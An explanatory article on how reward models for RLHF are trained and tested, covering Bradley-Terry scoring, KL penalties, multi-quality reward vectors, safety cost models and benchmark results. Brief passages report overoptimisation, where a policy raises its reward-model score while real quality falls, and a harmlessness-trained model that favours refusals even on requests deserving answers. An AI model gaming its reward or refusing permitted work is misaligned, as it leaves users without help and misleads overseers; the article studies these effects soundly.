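# Reward-model scores as training labels: reward vectors and safety scores in online updates

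## How a reward model's scores become training labels

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one or more numbers estimating how well people would judge the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a language model on human judgements of its answers. People compare a limited number of responses, and the developers train a reward model on those comparisons. The reward model then scores far more new responses, which the language model writes during training, and these scores replace human labels.

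*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the modern method to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human choices between short clips of play. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe for language models in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they update the language model by reinforcement learning, so that responses the reward model scores highly become more probable. Training today includes other stages, notably practice on maths and code problems whose answers a program can check. Developers still use reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or general helpfulness.

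The prompt is the text a user supplies, and the response is the text the model returns. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt, and training changes those probabilities. Sampling means drawing a response according to these probabilities, so the same model can give different responses to the same prompt.

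### Learning a score from comparisons

Human raters struggle to give accurate absolute scores and find it easier to choose between two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, *RLHF Workflow*, 2024). Reward models are therefore usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Some teams collect finer judgements. In Anthropic's early work, labellers rated how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, but the company reduced each rating to a plain choice before training the reward model. The chosen label means only that the labeller thought that response was better than the other, and both may be wrong.

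To turn such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden strength, here its score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose a reward model gives one response 2.0 and another 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first response is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 per cent. With a gap of 3 the chance rises to 95 per cent, and with no gap it is 50 per cent.

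Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a less probable choice changes the parameters more.

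The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so 12.0 and 11.0 yield the same 73 per cent as 2.0 and 1.0, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Training also doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and judges it by its accuracy on comparisons kept out of training and by the behaviour it produces downstream.

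The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone. A reward model fitted to their choices will reproduce some of these weaknesses.

### The online loop

Once the reward model exists, training proceeds in rounds. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores every response. The training program converts the scores into labels, which can be pairs (the higher-scoring response chosen, the lower rejected) or numerical rewards for single responses. An update then makes higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The next round begins with new responses from the updated policy. ChatGPT's training follows this cycle, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI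 scores each response with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a reward model of 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs, then used it to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt. For policies that reason at length before answering, the reward model normally received only the question and the final answer. The researchers discarded each batch after one update and sampled a new one, so the policy always learned from its own latest output. Policy training took about 800 updates.

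The loop raised the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, a benchmark on which another language model judges the quality of answers. But it lowered the model's score from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, where a program checks compliance with explicit instructions such as a word limit. The researchers attributed the drop partly to overlap between their training prompts and the test's, and partly to a conflict between what the reward model scored highly and what strict instruction-following requires. They recovered the loss in a later stage with a different reward.

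People could not have labelled that run as it went along. With a batch size of 128 and eight responses per prompt, 800 updates use about 100,000 responses if the batch size counts responses, or about 820,000 if it counts prompts. The policy writes new responses in each round, so existing labels could not cover them. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for a judgement by an AI model. Delay is a bigger obstacle than price, because companies that supply human labels deliver them in weekly batches. At one delivery per update, 800 updates would take about fifteen years.

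The alternative is to train once on a fixed set of human labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, updates the policy directly from stored preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. It takes less compute and is easier to run. However, other models or an older version of the policy wrote the responses in the set, and the labels provide little information about responses unlike those. The policy's responses can move far from those in the set during training. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run from 2022 in which the trained policy gave responses, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times the probability that the starting model gave them.

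Online training is popular, but it is less clear how much it gains from closing that gap. Dong and colleagues write that it is widely reported to beat its offline counterpart "by a large margin". Lambert, reviewing comparisons of reinforcement learning and DPO, puts DPO only slightly behind and thinks the choice of data often matters more than the algorithm. Training data also doesn't have to come from the policy itself. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, the developers took every chosen response from one large outside model and every rejected response from a small one. The evidence favours online training but doesn't show that it is necessary.

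"Online" training can also be slower. In the version Dong and colleagues describe, developers collect a batch of new pairs from recent policies, add it to all the earlier ones, and train again on the combined set. In both versions, the reward model's scores can completely replace new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its prompts from a public dataset of human preferences but doesn't use the dataset's labels in reinforcement learning, where an off-the-shelf reward model supplies every reward.

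Dong and colleagues conjecture that the substitution works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than a model that writes them. Similarly, people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either.

### The reference policy and KL divergence

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, and its scores are most reliable for similar ones. If an update aims only for higher scores, the policy's responses can become so different from that set that scores rise while real quality falls (overoptimisation). Many developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy, and penalise the trained policy for moving away from it.

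Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. For each response the trained policy writes, the training program divides the probability that policy gave it by the probability the reference policy would have given it, then takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained policy's responses. If a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference policy gives each a 50% chance, the divergence is zero when the trained policy does the same, 0.37 when it gives them 90% and 10%, and 0.64 when it gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence grows fastest when the trained policy gives high probability to responses that the reference policy would almost never have written.

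In training, the penalty comes off the score:

reward used = score − β × ln(policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

The developer sets β, which controls how strongly training pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. If a response scores 2.0 and the trained policy is ten times as likely as the reference policy to write it, then at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, and the reward drops to 1.77. If the response's probability had instead grown by e^25, the factor in Anthropic's run, the penalty would be 2.5 and the reward would be −0.5.

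Most RLHF implementations in 2026 include such a penalty, according to Lambert, but training can work without it. NVIDIA's researchers removed it for *Nemotron-Cascade* and got 91.0 on ArenaHard, compared with 90.0 in a run that kept a small penalty. The two runs also differed in how they averaged the loss and rescaled the rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The researchers attribute the stability of training without these aids to the strength of their large reward model. Their early runs with a 7-billion-parameter reward model had needed such aids to stay stable for longer.

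### One score, a reward vector, a safety score

The discussion so far assumes the most common design, in which the reward model gives each response a single score. That score has to combine every quality the labeller cared about, so a long, accurate answer and a short, friendly one may get the same score for different reasons.

Some reward models output a reward vector instead, a list with one score per quality. ArmoRM, an open model from 2024, predicts 19 scores, including ones for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It then combines them into one number using weights that depend on the prompt, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes. Reducing a vector to one number is called scalarisation, and most training algorithms require it at some point because an update has to favour one response over another overall. With a vector, the developer can see the separate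 scores and choose how to weight them.

A safety score, or cost, comes from a model trained separately to estimate how harmful a response is. A positive cost here means the response is unsafe, and a negative cost means it is safe. Comparisons alone cannot determine the sign, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the gaps between scores. It can rank two responses by harm without establishing whether either one is harmful. Juntao Dai and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by adding a second training term that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises their cost model for reacting to alarming keywords rather than to meaning, and replaces it with a different one.

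An invented case shows how the three kinds of output can pull apart. Four responses to one prompt have received these scores, with the quality score as the plain average of helpfulness and correctness and no weight on verbosity:

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Quality score | Safety score (cost) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −2 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1 |
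| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | −4 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |

Which response training favours depends on how the developer uses the scores. Response B has the highest quality score, so training on quality alone would make it more probable, even though it is the only unsafe response of the four. Training on the safety score alone would favour C, which is short and only moderately helpful. If the developer rules out every response with a positive cost and ranks the rest by quality, A comes first. The quality scores of C and D differ by only 0.05, so they don't show that D is more helpful and C is more correct.

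A developer who wants to train on such scores works through these steps in order:

1. Produce the scores, as a single number or a vector.
2. Test the reward model against human judgements held out of its training.
3. Turn the scores into preference pairs and similar labels, or use them directly as rewards.
4. Produce a safety score and decide what it may override.
5. Update the policy, sample new responses and score them again.
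6. Check the updated policy for errors that began in the reward model.
7. Limit those errors and repair the ones that have got through.

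## Producing a reward vector

A reward model that outputs several scores needs labels for several qualities and a final layer with one output per quality. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, ArmoRM, whose design much later work builds on. ArmoRM learns from absolute ratings, in which a rater grades each response on its own. Developers had often reduced such ratings to preference pairs before training, which loses information because two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3.

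### How ArmoRM works

The ratings cover 19 qualities and come from eight datasets. HelpSteer supplies helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback supplies an overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and a second helpfulness rating. Of the other nine qualities, five concern code, one is a safe-or-unsafe label, and three are overall grades. The developers rescaled every rating to a scale of 0 to 1. They kept the two helpfulness ratings as separate entries because 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer's responses, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's under different instructions.

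The backbone, meaning the network below the final layer, is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Dong and colleagues had already trained on comparisons. It converts a prompt x and a response y into a list of 4,096 numbers, written f(x, y). ArmoRM computes each score as a weighted sum of those numbers:

rᵢ = wᵢ · f(x, y)

Training looks for the weights wᵢ that make the squared error as small as possible across all the examples:

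loss = Σᵢ (rᵢ − ratingᵢ)²

No dataset rates all 19 qualities, so the sum for each example covers only the ratings it has. The developers froze the backbone, so training changed only the final layer and could run on an ordinary processor. But this makes every entry depend on features the backbone learned for a different task, predicting overall preference. The amount of training data also varies widely between entries. Only about 30,000 of the roughly 585,000 examples have the safe-or-unsafe label.

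A further small network, the gating network, turns the 19 scores into one. Its input is the backbone's representation of the prompt alone. Its output is a set of weights gᵢ(x) that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) × r′ᵢ

where r′ᵢ is the score after a correction for verbosity. Fixed weights would suit some prompts badly. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a harmful answer, and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. The gating network learns its weights from about a million preference pairs while the backbone and the 19 scores stay fixed. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap between two final scores multiplied by a learned factor that starts at 100. Scores between 0 and 1 need such a factor. A gap of 0.02 would otherwise predict a 50.5 per cent chance of winning, but multiplied by 100 it predicts 88 per cent.

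In the earlier example, C's quality score (0.55) put it ahead of D (0.50). If the gating network gave helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and correctness 0.2 for that prompt, D would score 0.56 and C 0.52. No weighting of those two qualities could put A ahead of B, because B scores higher on both. The weights also can't depend on what a response contains, so if a prompt looks harmless and safety gets almost no weight, a dangerous answer's overall score is barely lowered.

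### The verbosity correction

Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel that out. The developers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had zero Spearman correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of raw values.

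Applied to the four responses with a multiple of 0.4, the correction changes the winner:

| Response | Quality score | Verbosity | Penalty | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A overtakes B, but the order depends on the multiple. B stays first if the multiple is below one third, and C also passes B if it is above 0.43. A multiple of 0.47 gives zero ordinary (Pearson) correlation over these four responses. B is also the only unsafe response, but it loses first place here because of its length.

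The correction penalizes padding and useful detail alike, so a long answer that is better because it covers more also loses points. A multiple that gives zero correlation on the reference dataset also may not do so for responses to a particular prompt, or for those a policy writes later in training.

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. The single-score model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's gain over the single-score model cannot be attributed to the vector alone, because ArmoRM also learned from extra ratings and preference pairs.

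### Separate models or a shared backbone

The simplest alternative is to train one reward model per quality. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 system that did this and combined the models' scores with fixed weights. Each additional quality requires its own labels and another model pass over every response.

Labels are the tighter constraint, because detailed ratings are scarcer than plain choices between two responses, and a model trained only on ratings tends to judge less accurately. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single-score model and a multi-quality model separately and combined their outputs. The combination was worse than an ordinary single-score model at picking the best of many sampled responses. They attributed this to the weak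 multi-quality model.

Their remedy was to put both kinds of output on one backbone and train everything together. One head (a small output layer) produces an overall score s, and another produces the vector. The loss adds the two tasks, each on its own dataset:

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected, according to s) + Σᵢ (rᵢ − ratingᵢ)²

Here P is the Bradley-Terry probability. Training updates this backbone, unlike ArmoRM's, so the plentiful comparisons improve the features the vector depends on. With the same ratings data, a 7-billion-parameter model of this design outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

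Zhang and colleagues also proved that a high overall score guarantees a minimum for the average of the vector, under assumptions that include a positive correlation between the overall score and the ratings. The guarantee doesn't extend to individual entries, so a response could have a high overall score and a respectable average but a very low safety entry.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, compared three designs on the same backbone, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2, and chose weights for the two qualities to suit the query. The researchers then trained:

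- a model with a single head for the weighted score;
- a sequential model, whose helpfulness and harmlessness heads they trained and froze before training a small network to combine the two outputs;
- a parallel model, which learned both qualities and the weighted score at the same time.

Ranking accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2 was as follows:

| Design | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) | Weighted score (%) |
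|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single head | – | – | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

The sequential model may have done worse partly because its combining network received only the two scores, although the correct weights depend on the query. The single-head model received the query and still did worst, so separate labels for each quality seem to have helped even apart from access to the query. All the labels came from GPT-4o, so the percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. The comparison also did not include fully separate models for each quality.

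Developers can also use many qualities to label response pairs without training the reward model to score each quality separately. Li and colleagues started with 100 safety rules and, for each pair of responses, selected five that were relevant to the prompt and on which the responses differed most. They used the average rating on those five rules to choose the preferred response, then trained an ordinary single-score reward model on the resulting pairs. Unlike ArmoRM's weights, the choice of rules adapts to the responses as well as the prompt. But the finished model doesn't produce separate scores that a developer could inspect or reweight.

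### Ratings or comparisons

Absolute ratings and pairwise choices usually come from different datasets, which makes it hard to tell which works better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both for the same responses. Annotators graded two responses on five qualities, then said which was better and by how much, with no option to declare a tie. After removing cases of strong disagreement or no clear preference, the researchers had 7,118 pairs. They trained versions of one 70-billion-parameter model on the two kinds of label and tested them on RewardBench:

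| Training labels | Score |
|---|---:|
| Ratings on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then choices as in the row above | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so differences of half a point are too small to rank the methods. Ratings and choices worked about equally well, and predicting five qualities didn't improve accuracy over predicting helpfulness alone. A helpfulness-only model is also simpler to use because it produces only one score, so there are no conflicting scores to weight and combine.

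Annotators' choices between responses capture differences that five-point ratings miss. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of cases. Converting ratings into pairs cannot recover those differences, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found in early experiments that training on such pairs produced weaker models. But ratings provide the fixed scale that Bradley-Terry scores lack, because a correctness rating of 4 is supposed to mean the same for every prompt. Ratings are therefore the more natural basis for a vector, with choices added to refine the overall ranking.

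### Whether the entries are really separate

The entries in a reward vector could have separate names, such as "correctness", and still all reflect one general impression of the response, whether there are five entries or 19. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a recent model related to ArmoRM. The model scores accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context from 1 to 5, and its final score is the unweighted mean of the five. For the test, an AI model edited 200 good responses, damaging one quality at a time, and people checked and corrected the edits.

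In every set of edits, the score for the damaged quality fell the most, but the scores did not separate the qualities well. Damage to clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86. Damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15, and 24 of the 200 damaged responses received a higher accuracy score than their originals. Counting only the change in the matching score, unclear writing would lower a response's final score by about 0.36 points, and inaccuracy would lower it by about 0.03. The ratio is rough because the edits may not have been equally severe, but a policy trained on the final score could gain much more from writing clearly than from being accurate.

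Some overlap between the scores is legitimate, since a muddled answer often does fail to follow instructions. The researchers therefore removed the part of each score that the average of the other four could predict, and did the same for the labels. The remainder of each score correlated most strongly with the remainder of its own label, at 0.59 to 0.79. The entries therefore contain distinct information, but it adds little to ranking. The five-entry model averaged 67.0 per cent over four benchmarks and two model sizes, against 66.4 per cent for a version trained to predict only the mean of the five labels.

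Evidence from inside ArmoRM is similarly mixed. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the internal directions associated with helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Pairs of directions had similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The parts of the network that contributed most to each quality overlapped less than in a single-score model (0.43 to 0.67, against 0.82 to 1.00). This lower overlap is weak evidence that ArmoRM represents the qualities separately, because Nadaf also found that a part's apparent contribution did not predict the effect of replacing its activity.

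### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The most detailed study of conflict between two qualities looks at single-score models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used a public dataset of comparisons with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They trained one model on the helpfulness part, one on the harmlessness part and one on both. Repeating this for six small language models with three random seeds each gave 54 reward models. Averaging their published results over tasks gives these accuracies:

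| Tasks | Helpful model (%) | Harmless model (%) | Mixed model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 helpfulness tasks | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| 6 safety tasks, mainly about refusing harmful requests | 10.2 | 91.5 | 60.5 |
| 2 safety tasks where answering is correct | 91.5 | 8.7 | 60.9 |

The mixed model scored about one point below the helpful model on helpfulness tasks, but 31 points below the harmless model on the six safety tasks. On dangerous requests, its accuracy was 41.6 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent for the harmless model. Part of the harmless model's lead came from favouring refusals almost everywhere, as its accuracy of 8.7 per cent on requests that deserve an answer indicates. The mixed model is more balanced but unreliable on both kinds of request. Even when it ranked two responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the helpful and harmless models.

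Tanwar and Atanasova also found that, of the items at least one specialist judged correctly, the mixed model judged 56.7 per cent correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62.3 per cent on safety tasks. These figures overstate the loss from mixing, because they also count items that specialists got right by luck.

To find a cause, the researchers picked out the neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active on each kind of data. The helpful and harmless models' sets overlapped by about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for randomly drawn neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons linked to only one quality lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared set is at most about twice as large as either of the others, so size doesn't explain the difference.

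They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model and scored whether the two specialists' activity changed accuracy in the same direction (+1 if always, −1 if the effects were always opposite). The shared neurons scored −0.50 on safety tasks, against +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that the two kinds of training use the same neurons in incompatible ways. The score on helpfulness tasks was close to zero (−0.04), so the evidence of conflict comes almost entirely from eight safety tasks.

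None of these models outputs a vector, and all are small, so the size of the losses may not carry over to current reward models. The study is still relevant to designs like ArmoRM, whose separate scores all come from a frozen backbone trained on overall preference. If that training has blurred the distinction between good and needless refusals, a new final layer may not be able to restore it. The better results for joint training in *Pragma-VL* don't necessarily contradict this, because each quality there had its own labels and output, whereas the mixed models had to fit both kinds of comparison with one number.

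### Checking an entry before using it

An entry's name describes its training labels at best, so a practitioner should first check who gave the ratings, under what instructions, and for how many examples. Label quality can vary between entries even within one dataset. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) examined training examples for signs of unreliable labels and found that the same example could look unreliable for one quality and reliable for another. A combined measure hid many of these cases.

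The next check is to edit responses as Wang, Wu and colleagues did, damaging one quality at a time and recording the change in every entry. The entry for that quality should fall most, by enough to matter in the final score, and should rarely rise. It is also useful to run the opposite test, changing only length or tone, which should leave the correctness entry unchanged.

A practitioner should then compare each entry with new human ratings of that quality rather than of overall preference. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, AI models supplied the labels for all five entries, and the teachers who judged the final test said only which response they preferred. Good agreement with the teachers therefore doesn't establish that the accuracy entry measures accuracy. For safety, the practitioner should also train a model on safety labels alone and compare it with the safety entry on both harmful and harmless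 requests. If the safety-only model does much better on both, a separate safety model is worth the extra resources.

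## Testing the reward model against human judgement

Developers usually test a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that people judged better. With two responses per comparison, random scores would reach 50 per cent. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the gap is 0.01 or 3. It also depends on the quality of the human judgements, which often conflict, so perfect accuracy is out of reach.

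### How often people agree with one another

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same material. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated single responses from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43.5 per cent of responses, and 24.3 per cent received both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same, at 42.0 and 24.2 per cent, although correctness might seem a matter of fact. In MultiPref, annotators compared two responses, and in 45.6 per cent of pairs each response was preferred by at least one annotator. People agreed far more about harm, with fully consistent judgements on 87.1 per cent of pairs.

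These splits limit how accurate a reward model can be. If annotators split three to one on a pair, a model that matches the majority still differs from one annotator in four. Suppose four annotators judge every pair and disagree on 45.6 per cent of them. If every split is three to one, the best possible agreement with a randomly chosen annotator is 54.4 + 0.75 × 45.6, or about 89 per cent. If every split is two to two, the limit is about 77 per cent. Using the majority vote as the reference or discarding disputed pairs raises the limit, but discarding them leaves only the easier cases in the test.

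Not all of the disagreement is random error. For 28.2 per cent of the HelpSteer2 responses, the helpfulness ratings formed separate clusters, which suggests that annotators applied different standards. A single score for such a response can only be a compromise between those standards.

### Agreement with real choices

*DualEval* is a method for ranking language models that uses reward-model scores in place of human votes on open-ended questions. To check the substitution, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, compared two reward models with real choices by users of LM Arena, a platform where people vote between two models' answers. They left out ties. One reward model is LM Arena's own, with 32 billion parameters and more than five million human preference pairs in its training data. The other is a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The brackets give the 95 per cent confidence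 intervals that follow from the number of pairs:

| Domain | Pairs | LM Arena's model (%) | Public model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9 (67–80) | 57.3 (50–64) |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5 (80–92) | 70.8 (62–78) |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5 (65–77) | 65.5 (59–72) |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2 (70–78) | 59.6 (55–64) |

Across all 891 pairs, LM Arena's model agreed with the human choice about 75 per cent of the time and the public model about 62 per cent. On coding, the public model did little better than chance. LM Arena's model may have had an advantage, because its training data presumably included many votes from the same platform. Its accuracy could be lower for people with different tastes.

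The choice of reward model changed the conclusions drawn from the scores. On everyday questions, where *DualEval* has no answer key to stabilize the results, the two reward models' rankings of 18 language models correlated at only 0.25.

### RewardBench 2

The public model's weak agreement with users is surprising given its score of 78.4 on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and gets credit only if the good response scores highest. Random scores would get about 25 per cent in most domains. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores.

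The benchmark mostly tests for checkable faults, which helps explain why a model can do well on it and still predict users' choices poorly. Malik and colleagues avoided preference-based labels, which they considered too subjective. For factuality, two AI judges had to agree on which responses contained errors, and the researchers removed the examples on which they disagreed, about 30 per cent of the total. Programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and the researchers checked every maths example by hand.

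The following table gives the scores of the overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the best score in each domain among the 21 leading models in the published results:

| Domain | Prompts | Fault in the bad responses | Overall leader | Best in domain |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 66.3 |
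| Maths | 183 | Wrong answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Wrong choice between complying and refusing | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | Drifting off the question | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer, where several answers are right | 81.2 | 90.6 |

The top-scoring model overall averaged 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, had the best maths score. Small differences within a domain mean little. For example, the score of 66.3 for precise instructions is based on 160 prompts, so its margin of error is about seven points either way.

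The ties domain tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally correct answers, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. A policy asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly answer "red" or "green", so neither should score far above the other. Part of the ties score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and the rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. It passes both parts, because green beats brown by 1.6 while the two right answers differ by only 0.4. If it gave "green" 1.2 instead, the order would still be correct, but training would push the policy from green to red much harder than from brown to green.

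Older reward models scored much lower on the new test than on the original RewardBench. Wang, He and colleagues report that ArmoRM fell from 89.0 to 66.5. Since the 2025 results, other designs have matched the leader. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines an AI judge's scores with prompt-specific criteria and programmatic checks, and it ranked first in a comparison that included the Skywork model. *Skill-RM* (2026) still reports 84.1 for the Skywork model, against 76.5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 systems and classifies the benchmark as not saturated. Other benchmarks extend the format to longer work. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on research reports, also requires them to rank two to four reports in exactly the right order.

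### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Developers want to know whether a reward model that scores higher on such a test leads to a better policy. Malik and colleagues first tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without any training. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt, on tasks including maths, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' average results across these tasks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

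The relationship no longer held when they used reward models for training. They ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) averaged 60.3. The two right-hand columns below average different sets of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

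| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Built from Tulu models, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

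A very low score did predict a bad outcome, but among the nine sound, matching reward models, those with higher scores did not generally produce better policies. The reward model with the lowest score (49.8) produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest (68.7) produced a policy that scored 59.8. Across the nine, the correlation between reward-model score and policy score is about −0.26, which is no evidence of a relationship in so small a group.

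One likely reason is that something other than the reward model was limiting the policy. DPO on the same preference data reached almost the same level, so the limit may have been the data, the policy's size or the choice of tasks. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any decline later in training. Another reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and colleagues showing that the variance of a reward model's scores on the policy's own responses also affects training. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy learns little from them, even when they rank the responses perfectly.

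The model from which a reward model was built mattered more than its benchmark score. The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-N sampling, but the highest-scoring of them raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. This happened even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share a base model and differ only in their later training. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

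Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage has this effect. They found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the 16 responses in the sampling experiment also came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among them. The problem therefore probably starts as PPO changes what the policy writes. A reward model of the same lineage may stay accurate for longer as the responses shift, although three Llama-based models are little evidence for a general rule. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

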